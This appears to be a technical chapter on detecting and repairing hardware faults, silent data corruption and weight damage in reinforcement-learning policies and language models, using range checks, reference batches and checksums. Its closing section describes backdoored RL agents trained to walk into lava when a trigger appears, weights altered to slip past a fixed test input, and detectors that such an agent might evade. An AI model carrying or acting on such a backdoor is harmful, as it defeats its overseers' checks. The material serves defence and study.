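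They then damaged different parts of the trained drone network, repeating each test 100 times. Bit flips in the camera image did little harm, since they affected only one frame and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Flips in the activations did more harm, and flips in the weights did the most, because convolutional layers reuse each weight across the image. Permanent faults in the activations made the task impossible.

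The last layer, which directly determines the action, was the most sensitive. The first two convolutional layers were the most resilient, and the researchers attribute this resilience to the ReLU and max pooling that follow them. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small area, so it should hide errors that make a value smaller but not those that make it huge.

The drone's weights were 16-bit fixed-point numbers, in which each bit stands for a fixed amount. Wan and colleagues compared formats with 4, 7 and 10 bits for the whole-number part and found that the format with the narrowest range was the most robust. Flipping the highest of these bits changes a weight by 8, 64 or 512, depending on the format. These changes are far smaller than the 1.7 × 10^37 that a flipped bit can produce in a 32-bit floating-point weight, so the results may understate the danger in policies that use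 32-bit floating-point numbers.

For policies in use, Wan and colleagues checked the weights against the bounds (1.1a, 1.1b) and skipped any operation that involved a value outside them. Damaged policies with this protection succeeded twice as often in the maze and flew the drone 39% further than those without it. The check added less than 3% to the running time.

Skipping works well here because most weights are close to zero. If a weight of 0.05 is corrupted to 8.05, skipping it changes the sum much less than keeping it. Skipping would do more harm if the original weight had been large.

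### Several agents that share one policy

A follow-up examined agents that train together. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) used 12 maze agents and four drones, each learning in its own environment. The agents regularly sent their weights to a server, which returned a mixture to each of them:

new weights of agent i = α × own weights + (1 − α) × average of the other agents' weights

As training continues, α approaches 1/n, where n is the number of agents, so each agent's weights approach the plain average. If a fault raises one weight by 8 in one of 12 agents, the average rises by 0.67. With four agents, it would rise by 2. Averaging makes the error small enough only if it was moderate to begin with, since a twelfth of 1.7 × 10^37 is still 1.4 × 10^36.

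A fault on the server did more harm than a fault in one agent because it reached every agent. But the group coped better with server faults than a lone agent did with its own faults, and larger groups were more robust. Wan and colleagues suggest that a policy trained in several environments generalises better, so it can recover when a fault takes it into unfamiliar states.

When the drones contacted the server less often later in training, faults in individual drones became more harmful because a faulty drone waited longer for good weights. The server also had fewer opportunities to pass on its own faults, so those became less harmful.

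To protect training, the server saved a checkpoint after every five exchanges. If one agent's reward dropped by more than 25% and stayed low, the program replaced that agent's weights with the checkpoint. If more than half of the agents showed such a drop, the program treated this as a server fault and restored the server. With this protection, the maze agents' success rate stayed above 96%, and the drones flew more than 712 metres.

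During use, the same range check multiplied the success rate of damaged maze policies by 3.3 and the drones' flight distance by 1.4, with less than 2.7% extra running time. For comparison, the researchers estimated that running three copies of the hardware and taking a majority vote would shorten the safe flight distance of a small commercial drone, the DJI Spark, by 87.8% because of the extra weight and power consumption. The range check may therefore suit a small drone better than the triplicated hardware, even though it misses some faults.

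These early results come from simulations with random faults. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) covers deliberate attacks, including on a DQN agent. The researchers found attacks that worked, but useful faults were harder to time on the DQN because it takes many more clock cycles to choose an action than simpler agents do. Some of the simpler agents' corrupted weights were NaN, so NaN handling matters in practice.

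### What stays within the range

A sign flip can ruin an important weight without moving it out of range. If the first cart-pole unit's weight on the pole's angle changes from 10 to −10 and the layer's weights run from −12 to 12, a range check on the weights finds nothing. When the pole falls right, the unit's sum drops from 0.7 to −0.3, so it outputs 0. When the pole falls left, it outputs 0.3. Both outputs are normal activations.

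This problem is specific to formats where the sign bit only reverses the sign. In two's complement, the fixed-point encoding that Wan and colleagues mention, the sign bit represents a large negative number. With 4 bits for the whole-number part, flipping the sign bit turns 0.05 into about −15.95, which a range check would catch.

Range checks can also miss small changes and reordered weights. One flipped fraction bit rarely matters, but a bad file conversion can alter every weight slightly or put a layer's weights in the wrong order. Reordering doesn't change the minimum or maximum, so a scrambled layer passes the check even though it no longer computes anything useful. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would reveal the corruption immediately.

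A single large weight also makes the check less sensitive for the whole layer. With bounds of −0.44 and 0.55, the check catches a weight that jumps from 0.05 to 0.8. It misses the same jump in a layer with an uncorrupted weight of 10, because the bounds have to include 10. Separate bounds for each unit would help but would require storing more numbers.

Activation checks can also flag healthy values. Suppose the developer records the first unit during ordinary play and its highest activation is 0.7, which gives an upper bound of 0.77. Someone then pushes the pole hard, and it leans 11 degrees to the right. The angle alone raises the activation to 1.9. If the program sets the activation to zero, the policy loses the unit that detects the fall when it most needs it. Clipping the activation to 0.77 would at least preserve the information that the pole is leaning right.

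The best response to a flagged activation therefore depends on the likely cause. Setting values to zero worked better than clipping against faults in Geissler and colleagues' classifiers, but clipping is probably safer when unusual states are common. Adding rare states to the probe set makes false alarms from such states less likely, but it widens the range and lets more faults through. The developer can also check the weights after each alarm. If the weights are intact, the cause is either an unusual input or a brief calculation error, and running the same input again should show which.

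### How training turns a brief error into lasting damage

Silent data corruption is a wrong hardware result that raises no error message. When the weights are frozen, a brief calculation error affects one action and then disappears, but during training it can change the weights.

A wrong activation enters the gradients of the next layer's weights, because it is a factor in each of them. Errors can also occur while the program is computing the gradients. Either way, the optimiser then uses the wrong gradient g to update its running averages. With common settings, and leaving out small corrections, Adam computes

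m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

change in weight = −η × m/√v

where η is the learning rate. If a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time, then m is 0.01, √v is also 0.01, and the weight moves by η at each step.

Now suppose one corrupted gradient is 1,000. This raises m to about 100 and √v to about 32, so Adam moves the weight by only about 3.2η. Even if the next gradient is correct, m still contains 90% of its inflated value, so the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction and has moved by about 32η in total by the time the effect on m fades. The effect on v lasts much longer. With √v at 32 instead of 0.01, correct gradients barely move the weight, and v takes roughly 16,000 steps to return to its normal size.

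Many training programs clip the gradients, shrinking them all by the same factor if their combined size exceeds a limit. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that this prevented most severe failures. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient made v infinite, and training stopped. But if the combined size overflows to infinity, the shrinking factor becomes zero, so the program discards the whole batch and the optimiser continues on its old momentum.

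In reinforcement learning, errors in the critic's calculations can also reach the policy through δ. The silent data corruption studies described below trained language models, so they show how such errors can behave but not how often they damage a robot's policy.

### Faulty hardware and a normal-looking loss

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real hardware faults instead of simulated ones, using 15 machines that a cloud provider had removed from service because they produced wrong results. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, with every source of randomness fixed, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

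The gradient errors were at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's size. During training from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights gradually drifted apart. On one machine, the weights matched the healthy copy exactly for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Some machines made far more errors than others, but the weights drifted at about the same rate on most of them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly push training onto a different path, and that the training problem determines how far the paths separate.

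Training that follows a different path doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. These models' answers differed from the healthy model's no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped shortly before the end of training on one task. The resulting model had an accuracy of zero, compared with 91% for the healthy one. Similar jumps happened earlier on two other machines, and training recovered.

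Inspecting the calculations also affected how often they went wrong. One machine rarely produced a mismatch when Ma and colleagues compared results after every part of the network, but it produced one at every step when they compared results only once per step. The frequent comparisons left the processors less busy, which probably made errors less likely. A fault that appears only under heavy load may therefore disappear while a developer records activations.

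### Catching errors before they reach the weights

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, usually caused little lasting harm. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised the combined gradient size from about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10^19.

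The detector computes the root mean square of the weight updates in each group of weights, takes the largest result, and checks for a sudden jump from one step to the next. A jump in the gradients makes the detector more sensitive. If it raises an alarm, the program repeats the step. In models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this method brought the final loss back to the level of fault-free runs and added about 1% to the training time. Without it, each fault set training back by the equivalent of 30 to 40 steps. The test faults were far more frequent than those in real data centres, and the researchers switched them off while repeating a step.

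Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, monitor activations more directly. They trained two language models on six graphics processors that held identical weights but worked on different text. In selected layers, the program measured how much the typical size of the activations grew or shrank:

gain = log(RMS after) − log(RMS before)

RMS is the root mean square of the activations. The program compared each processor's gain with the median of the other five and raised an alarm if the difference was much larger than in recent fault-free steps. Unlike a fixed range, this comparison adjusts as the activations change during training.

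Some errors barely affected the size of the activations. Language models use "queries" and "keys" to calculate how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. Errors in the queries and keys changed the loss only slightly at first but caused the greatest lasting deviations. Xia and colleagues therefore computed both twice and compared the results, which caught every error they injected there.

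Over 1,628 fault-free steps, the two checks together gave one false alarm. The table shows the share of forward-pass faults that they caught.

| Corrupted values per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The low false alarm rate is partly due to a careful choice of threshold. In a test with the Llama model, the activation check alone caught all 48 small faults at its most sensitive setting, but it also gave alarms on 33 of 200 fault-free steps. At the chosen setting, it gave no false alarms but caught only 17 of the 48 faults.

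Xia and colleagues reduced the damage from gradient errors without trying to detect them. They multiplied the loss by 2^15 before computing the gradients, then divided the gradients by 2^15 before the update. This leaves the update unchanged but alters the exponent codes in between. For example, a gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. The fourth bit from the left is 0, and flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the code is 122 and the fourth bit is 1, so flipping it divides the gradient by 65,536. The top exponent bit is still 0, so flipping it remains dangerous.

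With all three measures, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of the fault-free run even when each fault corrupted 100,000 values. Without protection, training diverged. The measures increased running time by between 1.7% and 6.8%.

Developers could try parts of this in reinforcement learning. Computing a small policy's activations twice takes little compute, and the results should match exactly if the software is deterministic. This catches brief errors but misses a permanently damaged weight, which gives the same wrong answer both times. The comparison between processors needs several copies of the policy running in parallel, which is common when training in simulation but not possible for a single drone in flight with only one copy.

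## Comparing a damaged policy with a healthy one

Range checks miss flipped signs and scrambled layers. A developer who recorded the policy's activations while it was healthy can detect either fault by checking whether the network still produces the same activations on the same inputs.

### A reference batch for every checkpoint

The recording has to exist before anything goes wrong, so it makes sense to save one with each checkpoint:

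1. Choose a batch of observations, including some rare states, and save them as they arrive from the environment, before any preprocessing.
2. Run the frozen policy on them. Save the preprocessed observations, every layer's activations and the final outputs. For cart-pole these outputs are the action probabilities, since sampled actions differ from run to run.
3. After loading, copying or converting the policy, run the same raw observations through the whole program again.
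4. Compare the two recordings stage by stage, starting with the preprocessed observations, and find the first stage that differs.

The cart-pole policy produces 74 numbers per observation, so a batch of 200 takes about 59 kilobytes.

Suppose the damaged weight connects a unit in the first hidden layer to one in the second. The preprocessed observations and the first layer match the recording, and in the second layer only one of the 32 columns differs. The fault must be in that unit's incoming weights or bias. If the developer also saved the pre-activations, the size of the difference identifies the weight. When only the weight from unit j has changed, from w to w′, the sum changes by

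z′(x) − z(x) = (w′ − w) · hⱼ(x)

The differences across the batch are therefore proportional to unit j's activations. In the earlier example, a bit flip changed a weight from 0.05 to 0.8, and the sum rose by 0.525 when unit j's activation was 0.7. Dividing 0.525 by 0.7 gives 0.75, and subtracting this from 0.8 recovers the original weight.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to repair language models. After each response, it runs a fixed test input and compares the final layer's output with a stored reference. If the two differ, it clears the cache, in case the error is there, and then searches for the faulty layer. It locates the damaged rows and columns of the weights and solves linear equations to recover the original values. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and needs extra storage equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size.

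The researchers tested detection by flipping single bits, 500,000 times in each of ten models. With an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2-3B, a test input of one token (a word or part of a word) revealed 8% of the flips. Ten tokens revealed 68%, 200 tokens 97%, and 1,000 tokens 99%. At 200 tokens, the test detected 91% to almost 100% of the flips, depending on the model, and added between 1% and 7.7% to the running time. The undetected flips were mostly in the least significant bits and did not noticeably change how well the models predicted text.

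Policies need varied inputs for a similar reason, since the damage in the cart-pole example shows only when the pole falls right.

### Why the first difference matters most

Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, so an error in one layer usually changes the activations in all later layers. If a single unit in the first hidden layer of the cart-pole policy gives the wrong output, the activations of all 32 units in the second layer may differ from the recording, even though those units' own weights are intact.

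To check the second layer separately, the developer can feed it the saved activations of the healthy first layer. If the second layer's output then matches the recording, that layer is sound. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automates a version of this for programs that train a language model on many processors at once. It runs the program alongside a trusted single-processor version and compares the intermediate results. To find the source of a difference, it overwrites the inputs of every module with identical values in both versions, so errors can't spread between modules.

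Jiang and colleagues studied a bug that made the program look up the wrong word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in the network's input. The differences were large in the first few layers, but the later, correct layers gradually reduced them, so comparing only final outputs could miss a fault. The loss took about 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct run's by 3%. Comparing intermediate results revealed the bug after one training step, in 54 seconds. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the team reproduced, and three new ones.

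### Allowing for rounding

On the same computer with deterministic software, the two recordings of a policy should match exactly, so any difference deserves attention. On a different processor or library version, rounding can differ slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A convenient measure of the difference between a saved activation matrix A and a new one B is

relative difference = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

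where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

A single fixed tolerance doesn't suit every layer, because rounding errors build up with depth. Jiang and colleagues estimate the tolerance by running the trusted program twice, the second time with small random changes to its inputs. These changes are about as large as the number format's rounding error, which is roughly one part in 10 million for 32-bit numbers. The difference between the two runs at each layer shows how much disagreement to expect from rounding alone. In their examples, bugs caused differences around 100 times the format's rounding error, while correct programs differed by about the rounding error itself.

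The mathematical argument applies to newly initialised transformers, the networks behind language models. A trained policy may amplify small changes more, but the same experiment is easy to run on one. Comparing each unit's column separately also helps, because when the formula covers the whole layer, a unit with large activations can hide a change in one with small activations.

### Why the healthy policy must be the same one

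The healthy policy has to come from the same training run as the damaged one. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the policy's actions unchanged. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10^35 possible orders, and the random initial weights determine which one a training run produces. Unit 7 in one run's policy may therefore have the same function as unit 23 in another's, or it may have no counterpart there.

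Activation sizes can differ too. If someone doubles a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, its activation for a falling pole rises from 0.7 to 1.4, but the next layer receives the same input. A unit-by-unit comparison of two equally good policies would therefore show differences almost everywhere.

A developer can compare the action probabilities of a damaged policy and a healthy one, along with some properties of a whole layer. For example, the developer can check whether two observations that produce similar activations in one policy also do so in the other, which doesn't depend on the order of the units. These comparisons don't identify which weight is damaged.

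### What a checksum can and can't show

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's bytes. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit almost certainly changes the code. If the checksum matches the one computed when the file was saved, the file is intact. This test is faster than running the policy and also detects changes to weights that don't affect the results on the reference batch.

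Saving the same policy on two computers can give two different checksums, because the saved file can contain more than the weights. According to Stable-Baselines3's *On saving and loading*, a saved agent also includes the optimiser's state, the library version and information about the computer. A separate checksum for each layer's weights avoids this problem and shows which layer changed.

A matching checksum doesn't show that the program uses the file correctly. Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* warns that the library's load function creates a new agent and doesn't alter an existing one. A developer can easily create an agent, call load on it and ignore the result, which leaves them with the original agent and its random weights. The file is intact, but the reference test shows different activations starting at the first hidden layer.

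Preprocessing can also go wrong unnoticed. The manual's example with a simulated running robot saves the averages and spreads for standardising observations in a separate file. In *Trouble reproducing results*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user had trouble reproducing the results of a published Walker2d agent. The user's code downloaded the agent but created a new standardiser, and the maintainers replied that it wasn't loading the saved statistics. A reference test would show this error in the preprocessed observations, before the first layer.

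Checksums are also of little help when a developer deliberately converts the weights to a smaller format. The conversion changes nearly every byte, whether or not it harms the policy. A common method divides the range of a layer's weights into 255 equal steps:

stored value = (w − min) / (max − min) × 255, as a whole number

Converting weights to 8-bit integers rounds them to evenly spaced values. If the weights run from −0.4 to 0.5, these values are about 0.0035 apart. A single weight of 10 widens the spacing to about 0.041, and weights of 0.05 and 0.06 become identical. If a program converts the weights only after loading them, the file's checksum stays the same and doesn't reveal the damage.

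*ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) compares such conversions layer by layer. The tool records a model running on a phone or similar device, runs the same data through a correct version of the program, and looks for the step where the results start to differ. A difference straight after preprocessing may mean that the image has the wrong brightness range. If swapping the red and blue channels removes the difference, the program was reading the colours in the wrong order. A difference that starts at a converted layer suggests that the conversion caused it. The paper reports that fixing such problems improved accuracy by up to 30%.

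| Fault | Checksum of the file | Reference batch |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in the saved file | Detected | Detected if it changes the activations by more than the tolerance |
| Flipped bit in memory after loading | Missed | Detected under the same condition |
| Weights never loaded into the agent | Missed | Differences from the first layer onwards |
| Standardising statistics missing | Missed if they are in another file | Differences in the preprocessed observations |
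| Conversion to 8-bit numbers | New file differs even if the policy still works | Size of the change at each layer |

A checksum of the weights in memory would also detect the faults in the second and third rows. Both tests take little compute for a small policy, so there is little reason not to run both.

### Switching off blocks of units on purpose

A difference in the activations shows that something has changed, but the change may not affect how well the policy performs. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, studied this by damaging healthy policies and comparing each with its undamaged version. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic for continuous actions. The actor had two hidden layers of ReLU units, 400 in the first and 300 in the second, with layer normalisation. They trained an agent for 800,000 steps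 on each of three tasks:

- In cart-pole swing-up, the agent has to swing the pole upright by moving the cart and then balance it.
- In pendulum swing-up, it does the same with a pendulum that has no cart.
- In cart-pole balancing, it only has to keep the pole upright.

They then set a block of neighbouring units in one layer to zero for a whole episode, recorded the return, and repeated the test with the block 10 units further along. The blocks covered between 5% and 90% of the layer. They rescaled the returns so that the undamaged agent scored 1 and the worst result on each task scored 0. The table shows how the average effect changed with block size.

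| Task | Units removed from the first layer | Units removed from the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Sharp decline even with small blocks |
| Pendulum swing-up | Slow, steady decline | Little effect up to a third of the layer |
| Cart-pole balancing | Generally no effect up to half of the layer | Sharp decline even with small blocks |

The effects of individual ablations varied widely around the averages. With blocks of 30%, most first-layer ablations harmed both swing-up agents, but some did almost nothing and a few raised the return. Many second-layer ablations on pendulum swing-up also had no effect or helped. On the two cart-pole tasks, nearly all second-layer ablations of this size did serious harm.

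Meyes and colleagues suggest that the blocks that could be removed without harm were unused, or that other units carried the same information. Where removal raised the return, they suspect that the removed units had been interfering with others. Ruling out chance would take more episodes and more agents.

They also propose that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart, since each layer mattered most in the two tasks that need the skill proposed for it. The evidence for this is thin. The three agents were separate networks, and another training run might split these skills between the layers differently. Layer normalisation might also have reduced the effect of first-layer damage by rescaling the sums in the second layer.

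The block positions overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate blocks would. In the 400-unit layer, neighbouring blocks of 120 units share 110 of them. The paper also reports 29 positions throughout, but under its procedure a 30% block has 29 positions in the first layer and only 22 in the second.

### Correlations between units and actions

Meyes and colleagues also examined how the damage changed the remaining units. For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its activation and the agent's action over an episode:

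rᵢ = Σₜ (hᵢ(t) − h̄ᵢ)(u(t) − ū) / √[Σₜ (hᵢ(t) − h̄ᵢ)² · Σₜ (u(t) − ū)²]

Here u(t) is the action at step t, and a bar marks an average over the episode. A correlation near 1 or −1 means the unit is active mainly when the agent pushes in one direction.

In the undamaged cart-pole swing-up agent, most of these correlations were weak. Removing units 100 to 119, which make up 5% of the first layer, made the agent fail and raised both the average correlation and the variance across units. Removing units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, but the paper describes the effect on the correlations inconsistently, first as a general increase and later as unusually low values. Removing almost any other 5% block left the return and the correlations close to normal.

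The correlation pattern that accompanied high returns depended on the task. On cart-pole swing-up, the best returns came with a low variance. On cart-pole balancing, only ablations that kept both the average and the variance low had high returns. On pendulum swing-up, higher values came with better returns, and some ablations that raised both above the undamaged agent's level improved its score. Because no single pattern is healthy for every policy, a damaged policy has to be compared with the same policy before the damage.

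A changed correlation may still be a consequence of the failure, because each agent produced its own episode. Running both agents on the same reference batch would separate the effect of the missing units from the effect of the new states.

The researchers also plotted the activations at each step of an episode as a point in two dimensions, using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar activations close together. The undamaged swing-up agent's activations followed one path while it raised the pole, jumped to another while it steadied the pole, and then alternated between two paths as it pushed the cart back and forth. One damaged agent's activations were slightly off these paths from the beginning of the episode and left them completely just after the agent steadied the pole, which it then dropped. Such a plot can show when an episode starts to go wrong.

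The two paths probably reflect small differences between observations, such as the direction in which the pole is moving. Meyes and colleagues suggest instead that the same state may produce different activations depending on when it occurs, but this network has no memory, so identical observations always give identical activations.

They acknowledge that one kind of agent on three tasks is a narrow basis for general conclusions. The damage was also artificial. Setting a block of units to zero resembles units dying together, but a flipped exponent bit or a scrambled layer can produce large, wrong activations. A reference test would reveal even the harmless ablations, which would appear as columns of zeros.

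### Finding flipped bits without a clean copy

Sometimes the only copy of a policy is the damaged one. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) tried to locate flipped bits with and without a clean copy in two language models, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, each made of a long series of similar blocks.

With a clean copy, BitFlipScope gives both models the same text and measures how far the directions of their activation vectors differ after each block:

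d = 1 − (h_clean · h_damaged) / (‖h_clean‖ ‖h_damaged‖)

The first faulty block is the earliest one where d exceeds nearly all the values from comparisons between clean models. A sudden further rise in a later block indicates another fault. The program then finds the part of the block that differs most, compares checksums of its weight matrices, and checks individual weights only in a matrix that doesn't match. One drawback is that d, like effective rank, is unaffected by the overall scale of the activations.

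Without a clean copy, the program makes use of the way each block adds its result to its input:

output = h + α · F(h)

Normally α is 1. BitFlipScope changes it to eight values between 0.6 and 1.4, one block at a time, and measures how much the model's loss on test questions changes. Strengthening a damaged block usually makes the answers worse, while weakening it makes them better. The program adds up the absolute changes to get a score B for each block and compares it with the others:

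z = (B − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. A block with z above 6 counts as damaged. The program then switches off that block's contribution and repeats the search, in case a severe fault was hiding a milder one.

| | With a clean copy | Without a clean copy |
|---|---|---|
| What it can locate | Block, layer, weight and bit | Block only |
| Single flips | Correct in all 8 blocks tested, for five types of weight matrix | Correct in all 8 blocks tested |
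| Two damaged blocks | Both found in the example shown | Both found in two examples |
| Accuracy of the 3B model after repair | 61%, the original level | 51%, up from 3.2% when damaged |

The researchers had chosen flips that did severe damage, so these perfect scores give little evidence about milder faults. A clean 3B model produced no false alarms, even with a threshold of 3.

The method that works without a clean copy doesn't transfer directly to a small control policy. The cart-pole network has only two hidden layers, too few for one to stand out from the median, and neither adds its output to its input. A larger policy with residual branches might be suitable, but the developer would need a substitute for the loss on test questions, such as agreement with actions recorded before the damage. With a clean copy of the cart-pole network, finding the damage is trivial because a program can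 compare all 1,282 weights directly.

### Policies that someone has tampered with

All of these comparisons assume that the reference is healthy. Someone who controls the training program can add a backdoor by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. If the developer makes the checksum and the reference batch after that training, both will match the backdoored policy. Its activations will also look normal on any probe set that doesn't contain the trigger.

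An attacker who alters the weights later has a harder task, but knowing the test input makes it easier. Karamat and colleagues point out that the fixed input in LM-Fix may leave some weights unused, so an attacker could change only those. A checksum would still reveal the changes unless the attacker can also replace the stored checksum.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, looked for backdoors while the agent was running, focusing on triggers made of ordinary parts of the environment. In Breakout, an earlier defence that filters unusual patterns out of the screen removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner, but not one that was a missing brick.

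The main experiment used a grid world where an agent must cross a river of lava to reach a goal. Each level also contains three extra lava squares. During the backdoored agent's training, these squares sometimes formed a cross with the river, and the agent then earned a reward for walking into the lava. The researchers trained this agent and a normal one with PPO for 60 million frames. On 1,000 levels without this trigger, both agents succeeded about 95% of the time, so their returns did not reveal the backdoor.

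They then recorded the activations of 256 units in the backdoored actor, in 3,682 states where the goal was visible and 3,219 where the trigger was visible. Many units had clearly different activations in the two groups. This alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the trigger, a cross of lava, looks different from the goal, and a healthy agent would probably respond to them differently too.

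The detector needs no examples of the trigger. It works like a range check with a separate range for each unit:

1. Record the activations in 10,000 episodes without the trigger.
2. For each unit, find a low and a high limit, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. In a new episode, count the activations outside these limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

The number of out-of-range units matters because even a healthy policy has some. Each unit falls outside its own 2nd–98th percentile range in 4% of normal recordings, so with 256 units, about 10 are out of range at any moment on average.

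Vyas and colleagues tried nine pairs of limits with 80 thresholds each. The best combination flagged 92% of the episodes with the trigger and 3% of those without it. Most of the nine pairs had an AUC above 0.95, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of limits. However, a defender who has never seen the trigger can't tell which combination works best, and can only adjust the false alarm rate.

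Even a 3% false alarm rate is a problem if triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 episodes would produce about 9 correct alarms and 300 false ones. The alarm also has to come before the agent reaches the lava, but the published figures are for whole episodes and don't measure how early the detector responds.

The study covers one backdoored agent and one trigger in a simple environment. Vyas and colleagues don't report how often the detector would flag the cross-shaped lava in the normal agent, so the alarms might reflect an unusual layout more than a backdoor. They also didn't test whether an attacker who expects such a detector could train the policy to keep its activations within their normal limits when the trigger appears.
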